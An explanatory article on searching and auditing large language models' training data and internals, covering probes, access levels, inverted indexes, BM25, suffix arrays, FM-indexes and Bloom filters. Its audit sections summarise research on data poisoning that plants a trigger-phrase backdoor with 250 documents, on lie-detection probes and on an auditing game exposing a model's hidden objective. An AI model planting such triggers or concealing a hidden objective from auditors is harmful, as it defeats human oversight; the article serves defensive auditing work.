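# Searching and Auditing the Training Data and Internal Features of Large Models

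## What can be searched, and what a search result shows

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Its developers gather a training corpus, the collection of text or images a model learns from, and run a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its predictions, rather than writing the rules of prediction by hand. Anyone who wants to check what the model has learned can therefore examine the corpus and those numbers.

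Nobody can read through all of a large model's training data or all the numbers inside the model. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) describes modern corpora of trillions of words and word pieces, and Liu's largest index covers 83 terabytes of text. The numbers inside the model are fewer, but they are unlabeled. Auditors therefore rely on searches, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they take a search result to show.

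### From corpus to activations

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Unsearchable" might be split into "un", "search" and "able". For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. (Whole documents and images can have embeddings too. The aim is for similar items to have similar lists.) The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, which are adjustable numbers, then combines the products and passes the result on. The last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next.

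During training, the procedure compares the model's predicted probabilities for the next token with the token that actually comes next in the corpus, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this throughout the corpus. After training, only the weights remain. They contain no record of which document caused which change and no readable copy of the corpus, although models can sometimes reproduce passages word for word.

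An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer while it processes an input. Activations change with every input, unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends. A neuron is a single position in the list, so a layer with 4,000 neurons produces 4,000 numbers for each token. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents somewhere in those numbers, such as "this text is in French".

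*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the linear representation hypothesis, the usual working explanation of how a list of numbers can represent a property. The hypothesis is that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, that the concept's strength corresponds to how far the activation extends along that direction, and that concepts occurring together add up. Evidence supports this for some concepts, but some models also have concepts that don't fit the hypothesis.

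### Looking up a word and looking up a concept

Sharkey and colleagues recount how researchers found that single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Early work on neural networks had often proceeded as if each concept had its own neuron. The alternative is a distributed representation, in which a concept is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts.

A two-neuron example shows the difficulty. A model might represent "bridge" as the pattern (0.6, 0.8), meaning 0.6 on neuron 1 and 0.8 on neuron 2, and "French" as (0.8, −0.6). We can measure how much "bridge" an activation contains by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in the bridge pattern and adding the results.

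| Input text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Bridge score (0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a bridge, in English | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| In French, no bridge | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| About a bridge, in French | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

An auditor who looks for a single "bridge neuron" will fail here. Neuron 1 responds more strongly to French text without a bridge than to English text with one. Neuron 2 drops to 0.2 when text about a bridge is in French, although the concept is still present at full strength. The weighted sum gets all three cases right, but to compute it the auditor must already have the weights 0.6 and 0.8, which are not listed anywhere in the model. A real layer would have thousands of such weights per concept. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a long list of separate features, are one attempt to find them. The task is harder still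 if models store more features than they have neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds.

Each occurrence of the word "bridge" in a document has a definite position and the same six letters. A program can scan the corpus once, build an index of every place the word occurs, and use that index to answer later queries without scanning the whole corpus again. Methods that look up separate items in this way, whether words, strings or listed features, are called discrete methods. They are fast and easy to check. It is harder to say how much they can reveal about knowledge spread over many numbers, and the answer depends first on what the auditor is trying to claim.

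### Four claims an audit may make

Suppose an auditor searches a model's training corpus for a bogus fever remedy and finds forty pages that recommend it. This is evidence that the text is in the corpus. Readers of the audit will usually also want to know whether those pages influenced the model, whether the model represents the remedy, and whether it acts on it. Each of these needs its own evidence, because none follows from the one before.

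A text's presence in the training data is the easiest thing to establish. It requires a match, with its location, in the corpus that the developer actually used. A page in a raw web crawl may never have reached the model, because developers filter and deduplicate what they collect.

To say that certain pages influenced a model is to say that it would produce different outputs without them. The most direct evidence comes from training with and without the text and comparing the results. This is far too expensive at full scale, so attribution methods try to approximate it by estimating which training documents caused a given output. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports a direct experiment by researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.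 They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents into the training data. With 250, models of every size misbehaved when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt and behaved normally otherwise. The effect depended on the number of doctored documents rather than their share of the corpus. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

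In the runs with 100 documents, an auditor's search would have found the documents, but they did not reliably change any of the models. The positive result involved only low-stakes misbehaviour, and Anthropic notes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

A text's measured influence also depends on which version of the model is tested. Developers usually follow the main round of training with a shorter round of instruction tuning, which turns the "base" model into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) compares models before and after tuning, using planted text that favoured one name over another. All the base models shifted toward the favoured name. After tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest ones kept under 15%. An auditor who tested only the base models would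 have greatly overstated the influence that users of the tuned models would see.

A model represents an idea if some pattern in its activations tracks that idea. Showing that a page influenced the model does not establish this, since a page can change a model's outputs through its wording or layout. The forty fever pages might mainly have taught the model how health websites format their headings. The standard evidence for representation is a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell from the activations alone whether an input involves the concept. A probe that works on its own test set can still mislead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies by four language models, using cases in which the prompt had told the model to lie. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the probes averaged 0.99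 on the kind of lie they had learned from and 0.67 on other kinds. The paper plausibly suggests that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie rather than lying itself.

Finally, the model may represent an idea without acting on it. It might represent the fever remedy very well and use that representation to warn people against it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. To show that a representation affects the output, the auditor has to change the activation and see whether the output changes. In one of their examples, a researcher takes activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and inserts them into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the inserted activations helped produce it.

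### Levels of access

What the developer provides determines which of these claims an auditor can test. The table covers the four claims in three common situations. In the table, a "membership test" is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data.

| The auditor has | Presence | Influence | Representation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus and weights | Direct search | Attribution, or retraining on a small scale | Probes and feature searches | Interventions on activations |
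| Weights only | Membership tests | Very little, for want of documents to compare | Probes and feature searches | Interventions on activations |
| Outputs only | Weaker membership tests; passages the model recites | Guesswork | Inference from behaviour | Behaviour is visible, its internal cause is not |

Papers on auditing disagree about whether "white-box access" includes the training data. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (some internal information), white-box access (weights and activations, with permission to train the model further) and "outside-the-box" access (training data, code and documentation). Under this scheme, an auditor with full white-box access still cannot evaluate the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also says that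 white-box access typically excludes the training data, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count training data as part of white-box access in their glossary but as outside-the-box in their table of access levels. The phrase "white-box audit" therefore doesn't establish whether anyone examined the corpus. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) takes a better approach and grades access to the model separately from access to information.

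For most of the field's history, outsiders had little access to training data or model internals. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that the leading companies rarely, if ever, gave evaluators either one. This has begun to change. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access broadly comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as listing training and evaluation data among the things they may receive, depending on what each evaluation needs. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*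 (2026) that the assessors' access has a very narrow scope.

The value of deeper access depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues found that internals hardly helped an auditor estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups. This makes sense because the outputs already contain that difference. Internals helped a great deal with lie detection. A probe that saw one internal layer scored 0.92 after learning from 100 transcripts, while a probe without internals reached 0.90 after 3,000. Nearly all of the gain came from that one layer. The paper also cites an earlier auditing game, in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team limited to queries did not. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from this result alone whether the weights or the training data made the difference, because the successful team had both.

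### Precision, recall and rare content

Even a search of the whole corpus can return irrelevant documents and miss relevant ones. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search returns. Suppose a corpus contains 250 relevant documents, and a search returns 400 documents, of which 200 are relevant. Precision is 200/400, or 50%, and recall is 200/250, or 80%. A looser query usually raises recall and lowers precision.

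Precision is easier to measure than recall. The auditor can work out precision by reading the 400 results, but recall depends on the 50 documents that the search missed, and the auditor does not know that they exist. One remedy is to read a random sample of the corpus, which works well for common material. If 1% of all documents concern some topic, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 of them, enough to estimate the topic's share to within about 0.2 percentage points.

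It works badly for rare material, and the poisoning experiment shows that rare material can matter. Take the 250 documents that sufficed to change a model, and draw a random 1% of the corpus. Each document has a 0.99 chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all 250 stay out is

0.99^250 ≈ 0.08.

The sample contains 2.5 of them on average, and about 8% of the time it contains none.

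A 1% sample has a 92% chance of including at least one of the 250 documents, but one person could not realistically read it all. The largest model in the experiment trained on 260 billion tokens, so the sample would hold 2.6 billion tokens, or roughly two billion words. At 250 words a minute, reading it would take about 65 years of full-time work, and the reader would have to notice two or three odd documents and see that they belonged together. A small team could read a sample of 10,000 documents, but if documents average 1,000 tokens, the corpus holds 260 million of them, and the sample has about a 1% chance of containing even one of the 250.

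A random sample's expected recall equals the fraction of the corpus it covers, so an auditor who wants to find 80% of the relevant documents by sampling should expect to go through 80% of the corpus. With an index, a single query could return all 250 documents from a corpus of any size, but only if the auditor already knew a word or phrase they had in common.

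## Indexing a training corpus by word

The usual way to index a corpus by word is with an inverted index, which lists each word with the documents that contain it. It is called inverted because the corpus itself is a list of documents, each with its words. Stanford NLP's *A first take at building an inverted index*, a page from an online textbook, describes the structure as essentially unrivaled for efficient text search.

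### Building and querying the index

Consider two posts about a bogus fever remedy.

Post A: "Put an onion in your sock to bring down fever."

Post B: "Does an onion in your sock cure a fever? No. Doctors found that an onion does nothing for a fever."

The indexing program gives each document a number or letter and splits its text into terms. These are normally whole words, unlike a language model's tokens. The program then normalises the terms. It puts them in lower case and often strips accents and endings too, so that "Doctors" becomes "doctor". Next it sorts all the terms alphabetically, which brings every occurrence of a term together, and stores a list of places for each one. Four entries from the result look like this:

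| Term | Where it occurs (document: word positions) |
|---|---|
| doctor | B: 11 |
| fever | A: 10; B: 9, 20 |
| onion | A: 3; B: 3, 15 |
| sock | A: 6; B: 6 |

To answer the query "onion AND doctor", the program fetches two lists and keeps the documents that appear in both, which leaves post B. For "onion OR doctor" it keeps documents that appear in either list.

Phrase queries need the word positions. Both posts match "onion in your sock" because the four words are at positions 3, 4, 5 and 6. Without positions, a search for "Stanford University" would also return Stanford NLP's example sentence about the inventor Stanford Ovshinsky, who never went to university. Many search programs also let the user allow a word or two between the search terms, so that "climate change" matches "climate and change".

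A fuzzy query allows for misspellings. The program looks for indexed terms that differ from the query by one or two single-letter changes, then combines their lists as in an OR query. A fuzzy search for "fever" finds "fevr", but it also finds "never" and "fewer".

### Ranking the results

A query on a large corpus can match millions of documents, so search programs rank them. The standard formula is BM25, which Robertson and Spärck Jones (1994), in *Simple, proven approaches to text retrieval*, set out for non-specialists. Each query term that occurs in a document contributes

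log(N / n) × TF × (k + 1) / (k × (1 − b + b × L) + TF),

and the document's score is the sum of these contributions. N is the number of documents in the corpus, and n is the number that contain the term, so rare terms count for more. TF is how often the term occurs in this document. L is the document's length divided by the average length. The constant k controls how much repetition adds (at k = 0 it adds nothing), and b, between 0 and 1, controls how heavily the formula discounts long documents. Robertson and Spärck Jones found that k = 2 and b = 0.75 worked well in trials.

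Suppose posts A and B belong to a corpus of a million posts that average 10 words each. "Onion" occurs in 1,000 of them and "fever" in 10,000. In base 10, log(N / n) is 3 for "onion" and 2 for "fever". The query is "onion fever".

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative length L | 10/10 = 1 | 20/10 = 2 |
| TF, for each of the two words | 1 | 2 |
| Multiplier TF × 3 / (2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × L) + TF) | 3/3 = 1 | 6/5.5 ≈ 1.09 |
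| "onion" (3 × multiplier) | 3.00 | 3.27 |
| "fever" (2 × multiplier) | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Score | 5.00 | 5.45 |

Post B mentions each query word twice as often as post A but scores only 9% higher, because it is also twice as long and each repetition adds less to the score. Post B still ranks first, although it debunks the remedy that post A recommends. BM25 scores a document by how prominent the query words are in it, regardless of what the document claims.

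BM25 scores are only meaningful within a single query, so no fixed score marks a document as relevant. Scores can also differ between programs, which may use different variants of the formula. Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25* describes a variant that gives a negative weight to any word found in more than half the documents.

### From C4 to Apertus

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) produced some of the first documentation of a web-scale training corpus, C4, and put a searchable index of it online. C4 is a filtered English web crawl of 156 billion tokens. In *The ROOTS Search Tool*, Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023) indexed the 1.6 terabytes of text used to train the language model BLOOM, which covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. They cut the documents into snippets of at most 128 words and built 13 BM25 indexes, which together took up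 2.5 terabytes, more than the text itself. Snippets are easy to display, but a search for two words can miss a document in which the words are far apart.

The same year, *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) compared ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. The study combined programs that scan and count everything with searches in Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine built on inverted indexes.

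Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) used Elasticsearch at a much larger scale in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*. They indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, a family of open language models from Switzerland. The index covers about 4.8 trillion tokens of English web pages, 3.6 trillion of web pages in other languages, and smaller amounts of code, mathematics and books. If a search finds nothing, the text could still be in the 6.6 trillion tokens that were not indexed.

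The work ran on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer that ranked eighth in the world in June 2025. Alps uses Arm processors and does not support the standard Elasticsearch package, so the team built its own. The team also had to switch off memory mapping, which normally speeds up reading from disk. Including trial runs, the project took 7,741 node-hours (a node is one of the machines that make up the supercomputer), less than 0.1% of the computing used to train Apertus. Average peak memory stayed under 13 gigabytes for every part of the corpus. Disk space is a bigger concern, since the English index was 1.3 times the size of its text and one of the multilingual indexes was 2.8 times.

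Indexing speed levelled off at roughly 10,000 documents per second because of storage delay rather than processing power. Elasticsearch accesses storage twice in sequence for each document it adds, and each access takes about 50 microseconds. Each document therefore takes about 100 microseconds regardless of length, which limits the rate to about 10,000 per second. Indexing the English web pages took six days at 10,296 documents per second.

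Indexing ran at only 589 per second for the main European collection. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* attributes this to the variety of characters and accents, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the team was also filtering out duplicates during that run, and about 68% of the collection was duplicates. A smaller European collection, indexed without this step, reached 1,932 per second.

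The team timed queries for phrases of 13 lengths, from 1 to 300 words, and longer phrases generally took longer. An earlier report from the same group, *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025), timed about 50 queries of each type on a 400-gigabyte German index. Ordinary word queries averaged 0.19 seconds, phrase queries 0.09 and fuzzy queries 3.5. The abstract's claim that all searches take under two seconds is therefore wrong for fuzzy queries. Exact-string tools such as infini-gram, covered in the next section, are very fast on even larger corpora but make fuzzy queries much harder.

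### Slurs and hazardous chemistry in the Apertus data

The Apertus team searched for three lists of terms: a dictionary of derogatory language, a list of obscene words, and 17 chemicals connected with weapons. The table gives the number of matching documents, in millions, for the four languages where they used all three lists.

| Language | Derogatory terms | Obscene terms | Hazardous chemicals |
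|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,245.8 | 661.6 | 2.96 |
| French | 16.8 | 202.5 | 0.12 |
| German | 9.9 | 14.9 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 1.6 | 18.5 | 0.23 |

The 1.2 billion matches in the first row amount to nearly a quarter of the English web pages, which number about 5.3 billion based on the indexing rate and time. Many of the matching pages may not contain derogatory language, because the dictionary includes many general words. The most frequent matches in English relate to sex, and common matches in other languages include ordinary verbs for dying and killing. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues make the same point and add that removing every matching document would badly damage the model. They also note that Apertus does well on tests for toxic output.

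Obscene terms in French have 202.5 million matches, nearly 14 times the German figure. Three terms account for 189.6 million of them. One is spelled like the Spanish and Italian word for "with", another is spelled like the German word for "please", and the third becomes the name Peter once the index strips its accent. Esperanto has almost no native speakers, yet it has 3.1 million matches to Arabic's 1.7 million. The most likely explanation for these high counts is that many of the matches come from innocent words in other languages.

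Most of the chemistry matches were for common substances with many everyday uses. The more useful finding is that rare terms with little use outside weapons appeared in substantial numbers on non-English pages, which an auditor who checked only English would miss. However, the counts don't distinguish instructions from history books or safety notices that name the same chemicals.

### How keyword counts mislead

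Raw counts are a poor basis for comparing languages, even when every match is genuine, because the derogatory dictionary has 592 English terms and 31 German ones, and the corpus holds far more English text. Duplicates also distort the counts. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus of a trillion tokens, were duplicates. Comparisons need rates, such as matches per million documents, and word lists of similar coverage. The Apertus team reported raw counts because earlier research linked memorisation to how often something appears in training rather than to its share of the corpus. The poisoning experiment in the previous section also suggests that auditors concerned with influence should use raw counts.

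By default, Elasticsearch counts matches accurately only up to 10,000, according to Elastic's *The search API*. None of the average counts in the group's earlier report exceeds 10,000, even on indexes of several hundred gigabytes, so the limit may have lowered some of them.

Other errors can be found only by reading the matches. Piktus and colleagues found 231 references to the death of Queen Elizabeth in BLOOM's training data, but they concerned Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, not Elizabeth II. "LLM" meant "large language model" in the academic papers but mostly a law degree or a type of company in the web text. When they searched for the opening of a prompt known to elicit violent completions about Muslims from language models, they found papers studying that bias.

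Searches for misinformation have the same problem as the onion posts. In an example from their earlier report, Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched part of a web corpus for "vaccines cause autism". The top result of the word search was a parenting site's page explaining that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. When they required the exact phrase, the top five results included a page promoting the claim, but also one that posed the question and answered "No", and another reporting that a court had found no evidence for it.

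Mistakes like these matter more when a developer deletes every document that matches a word list. C4's developers did this with the same list of obscene words that the Apertus team later used for searching. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues also point out that it misses some harmful pages, because hateful text need not contain any listed word.

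### Estimating precision from a sample

Reading some of the matches helps deal with irrelevant ones. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) requires this of an AI agent that audits Slovak web text. Before reporting a problem, the agent must inspect documents that its search condition selects, know what the condition wrongly matches, and measure how much of the corpus the problem affects.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of the million short posts promote a bogus fever remedy. A search for "fever" returns 10,000 hits, with full counting switched on. The auditor reads 200 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 30 promote such a remedy. The estimated precision is 30/200, or 15%. Its standard error is

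√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.025,

and two standard errors either side give a range of about 10% to 20%. The 10,000 hits therefore contain roughly 1,000 to 2,000 relevant posts. To halve the width of that range, the auditor would have to read about 800 posts.

The sample must be random, because the 200 highest-ranked hits would show only how well the search does at the top of its ranking. The auditor also cannot reuse a precision figure from another corpus. When Elazar and colleagues searched for phone numbers by digit pattern and read 100 random matches from each corpus, precision was 100% in a collection of scientific papers and 7% in a collection of image captions.

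None of this measures recall, because a post that recommends an onion for "a high temperature" could never enter the sample. The 200 posts would look the same whether the search had found all the relevant posts in the corpus or only a tenth of them.

The 30 relevant posts can at least help improve the query. Robertson and Spärck Jones recommend scoring each word in the known relevant documents by r × log(P / Q), where r is the number of those documents that contain the word. P is the number of known relevant documents with the word divided by the number without it, and Q is the same ratio for the rest of the corpus. They first add 0.5 to each of the four counts so that a count of zero doesn't make P / Q zero or undefined. If "sock" occurs in 12 of the 30 posts and 1,000 posts overall, and "child" occurs in 20 of the 30 and 200,000 overall, "sock" scores about 34 and "child" about 18. "Sock"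 is therefore the better addition, even though fewer of the relevant posts contain it. Robertson and Spärck Jones suggest adding the top 10 or 20 words and searching again.

To estimate recall, the auditor needs a second method that finds documents differently. The auditor could use similarity search, which compares embeddings and can find a relevant post that shares no words with the query. Suppose the auditor reads the posts it returns and judges 400 of them relevant. If 240 of those contain "fever", the keyword search has a recall of about 60%. If the keyword search's 10,000 hits include about 1,500 relevant posts, the corpus holds about 1,500/0.6 = 2,500 relevant posts.

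To estimate recall, the auditor has to run both keyword search and similarity search on the same question and compare the results. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) instead searches for training documents that answer a question by keyword first, and tries similarity search only if every keyword result is irrelevant. This finds some documents that keyword search misses, but it gives no estimate of recall, because similarity search never runs when keyword search has found a relevant document.

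The 60% figure also assumes that posts found by similarity search are no easier to find by keyword than other relevant posts. They probably are easier, because both methods readily find a plainly worded post about a fever cure and may miss one that relies on slang or hints. If so, the true recall is below 60%, and the corpus holds more than 2,500 relevant posts.

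## Finding exact strings in trillions of tokens

Exact-string search finds every occurrence of a given sequence of characters or tokens in the indexed text and returns nothing else, so precision and recall for the string itself are both 100%. Errors come from using the string as a stand-in for something broader. A search for "put an onion in your sock" counts every occurrence of that phrase but misses a page that recommends "onions inside the socks".

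A word index finds a phrase by comparing the lists of positions where each of its words occurs, and the list for a word like "in" is very long. The tools in this section instead treat the corpus as one long string.

### Suffix arrays

Take the sentence "an onion a day or an onion a night". A suffix is whatever remains after cutting some number of words, possibly none, from the start. The sentence has nine words and therefore nine suffixes. In alphabetical order, word by word, they are:

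| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | a day or an onion a night |
| 2 | 8 | a night |
| 3 | 1 | an onion a day or an onion a night |
| 4 | 6 | an onion a night |
| 5 | 4 | day or an onion a night |
| 6 | 9 | night |
| 7 | 2 | onion a day or an onion a night |
| 8 | 7 | onion a night |
| 9 | 5 | or an onion a night |

The suffix array is the middle column: 3, 8, 1, 6, 4, 9, 2, 7, 5. The program stores only these numbers, since it can read the suffixes from the text.

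Alphabetical order puts all suffixes with the same opening words next to each other, so the occurrences of any phrase form one block. To find "an onion", the program first looks at the middle row, which begins with "day". "An" comes before "day", so it discards rows 5 to 9. It then looks at row 2, "a night", which comes before "an onion", and discards rows 1 and 2. Row 3 matches, so the block starts there. A second, similar search finds that the block ends at row 4. The count is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, and the middle column gives the positions, words 1 and 6.

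Each step of the search halves the number of remaining rows, so even a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes only about 40 steps. Counting a phrase takes the same time whether it occurs twice or two million times, because the program needs to find only the first and last rows of the block.

### Infini-gram

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) built suffix arrays for several open training corpora. Earlier systems counted phrases by listing each one in a table, which is practical only for short phrases. A table of all five-token phrases in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes. The suffix array covers phrases of every length in about a third of that space.

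The saving comes from a compact layout. Infini-gram replaces each token with an identification number that fits in 2 bytes, because the model vocabularies it supports have fewer than 65,536 tokens. Each entry in the suffix array takes another 5 bytes. For 1.4 trillion tokens, the index therefore needs

1.4 × 10¹² × (2 + 5) = 9.8 × 10¹² bytes,

or 9.8 terabytes, which agrees with the 10 that Liu and colleagues report. Building it took about two days on one machine with 128 processor cores. The first version of *Infini-gram* gave a time of under three days on an 80-core machine.

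Building such an index takes more disk space than this. The program splits a large corpus into shards, each with its own suffix array, and each shard must fit in memory during the build. Infini-gram's *Indexing Custom Datasets* recommends at most 0.4 tokens per byte of memory, so a machine with a terabyte of memory can handle 400 billion tokens at a time and would need four shards for this corpus. Temporary files take about 12 bytes for each token in a shard, or 4.2 terabytes. The builder should therefore have 14 terabytes free, on top of the original text.

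The finished index can stay on disk. On RedPajama, a 1.4-trillion-token corpus, counting the occurrences of a single token took 9 milliseconds on average, and counting those of a phrase of 2 to 1,000 tokens took 18 to 20 milliseconds. A free public service now covers corpora of up to 4.6 trillion tokens, and OLMoTrace, which traces a model's output to its training documents, runs on the same engine.

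Counts for a single string are exact, but counts for combinations of strings may be approximate. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, an AND query by default finds two terms only if they are within 100 tokens of each other. If either term has more than 50,000 matches, the program estimates the total from a random subset. The documentation warns that a query as simple as "birds AND oil" can return zero for this reason. Each response includes a field that marks approximate counts, and an auditor should check it before reporting that something is absent.

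### The FM-index

Pointers take up five of infini-gram's seven bytes per token. The FM-index, a structure that biologists often use to search DNA, drops most of the pointers and compresses the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the FM-index to web text.

The word "onion" is long enough to show how it works. We add an end marker, $, which sorts before every letter, then sort the suffixes and write down the character that comes just before each one:

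| Row | Suffix | Starts at letter | Character before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $ | 6 | n |
| 2 | ion$ | 3 | n |
| 3 | n$ | 5 | o |
| 4 | nion$ | 2 | o |
| 5 | on$ | 4 | i |
| 6 | onion$ | 1 | $ |

The last column, "nnooi$", is the Burrows-Wheeler transform of "onion". The first suffix, which is the whole word, has no character before it, so it gets the marker. Infini-gram mini stores this column in compressed form, with shorter codes for more common characters.

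To count a string, the program works backward from its last letter. For "ion", it goes through these steps:

1. The rows that begin with "n" are 3 and 4.
2. In both rows the character before is "o". These are the first and second "o" in the last column, so they correspond to the first and second rows that begin with "o", which are rows 5 and 6.
3. In rows 5 and 6 the characters before are "i" and "$". The only "i" corresponds to the only row that begins with "i", which is row 2.

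One row remains, so "ion" occurs once.

Step 2 works because the "o"s come in the same order in both places. Rows that begin with "o" are in order of whatever follows the "o". Rows with "o" in the last column are in order of their suffixes, and those suffixes are exactly what follows each "o". In general, let C be the number of characters in the whole text that sort before the new letter. The new range then runs from

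C + (occurrences of the letter in the last column above the old range) + 1

to

C + (occurrences of the letter in the last column down to the end of the old range).

For "o" in step 2, C is 4, so the range runs from 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 to 4 + 2 = 6.

Infini-gram mini keeps one pointer in 32 and uses the same trick to replace the rest. Suppose the only pointer left for "onion" is row 6's, which points to letter 1. To locate "ion", the program starts at row 2. The character before "ion" is the second "n", so the program moves to the second row that begins with "n", row 4. The character before that is the second "o", which leads to row 6. The program has gone back two letters and reached letter 1, so "ion" starts at letter 3. These steps also recover the letters "n" and "o". The program can rebuild any passage this way, so the index needs no separate copy of the text.

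Xu and colleagues indexed 83 terabytes of text in the equivalent of 99 days on one 128-core machine, and the index is 44% of the size of the text. Most of the text came from seven snapshots of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web. Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing the full archive, about 1,000 terabytes, would take 1,200 machine-days. The University of Washington's Allen School (2026) estimates that storing an index of that size with earlier methods would cost about $500,000 a month.

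Liu describes infini-gram mini as needing 12 times less storage than infini-gram, but that figure looks too high. Infini-gram's index of DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages, covers 4.34 trillion tokens and takes 30.4 terabytes at 7 bytes per token. Infini-gram mini's index of the same corpus takes 7.5 terabytes, about a quarter as much. The 12-fold figure makes sense only if the comparison is with a suffix array that has an entry for every byte of text rather than every token.

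The smaller index is slower. On the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, infini-gram counted strings of 10 and 100 characters in 13 milliseconds each, while infini-gram mini took 106 milliseconds for 10 characters and 696 for 100. Its search time grows with the length of the query because it processes one character at a time. On DCLM-baseline, 1,000-character queries averaged 25 seconds. Displaying 3,000 characters of a document can take 4.5 seconds, and searching for two terms together is impractical.

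### Bloom filters

Sometimes an auditor only needs to know whether a string is in the corpus. A Bloom filter checks this using a long row of bits, all 0 at first, and several hash functions. Each hash function maps a string to a position in the row, always the same position for the same string. To add a string, the program sets the bits at all its positions to 1. To test a string, it checks those bits. If any of them is 0, the program never added the string. If all of them are 1, it added either that string or other strings that together set the same bits. A Bloom filter can therefore produce false positives but not false negatives.

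With m bits, n strings and k hash functions, the false-positive rate is approximately

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, built a filter for the Pile with about 14 bits per string and a target rate of 1 in 1,000. The formula gives nearly the same rate. With m/n = 14 and k = 10, which is close to the best choice of k, it comes to

(1 − e^(−10/14))^10 ≈ 0.51^10 ≈ 0.0012.

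The filter takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the corpus. Cutting the error rate to 1 in 10,000 would raise this to about 36 gigabytes.

To save space, Marone and Van Durme divided the corpus into non-overlapping 50-character tiles and added only those to the filter. A query tests every 50-character stretch of a text, including overlapping ones. A copied passage of at least 99 characters must contain a whole tile, so the filter will detect it. The filter can miss shorter copies. A 50-character passage has a 1 in 50 chance of lining up exactly with a tile, and a 74-character passage has an even chance of containing one.

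Long texts produce false alarms. A 1,000-character text contains 951 stretches of 50 characters, so a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about one false match even if none of the text is in the corpus. Searching instead for chains, which are matches that start exactly 50 characters apart, makes false alarms much rarer. The text has 901 such pairs, each with about a one-in-a-million chance of matching falsely, so a false chain would turn up in fewer than one text in 1,000.

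Marone and Van Durme tested the filter on newspaper paragraphs from August 2023, almost three years after the Pile's release. They found isolated matches but no chains. Some isolated matches were real, including the name of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which is 50 characters long with its punctuation. The filter also separated new text from Pile text perfectly, in 0.015 seconds per document. A full-text search engine did equally well but took 11 seconds.

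The filter can't show the passage around a match or count how often a string occurs. It is especially useful for audits because it contains no readable text, so a developer can publish it without publishing the corpus. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a public filter, which an editor plugin uses to highlight output copied from the training data. Outsiders still have to trust that the developer built the filter from the real corpus.

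### Auditing benchmark contamination

Developers measure models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If the questions and answers are in the training corpus, a model may recall the answers and score higher than its ability warrants. Xu and colleagues used infini-gram mini to look for this kind of contamination in 24 benchmarks, checking up to 1,000 items from each.

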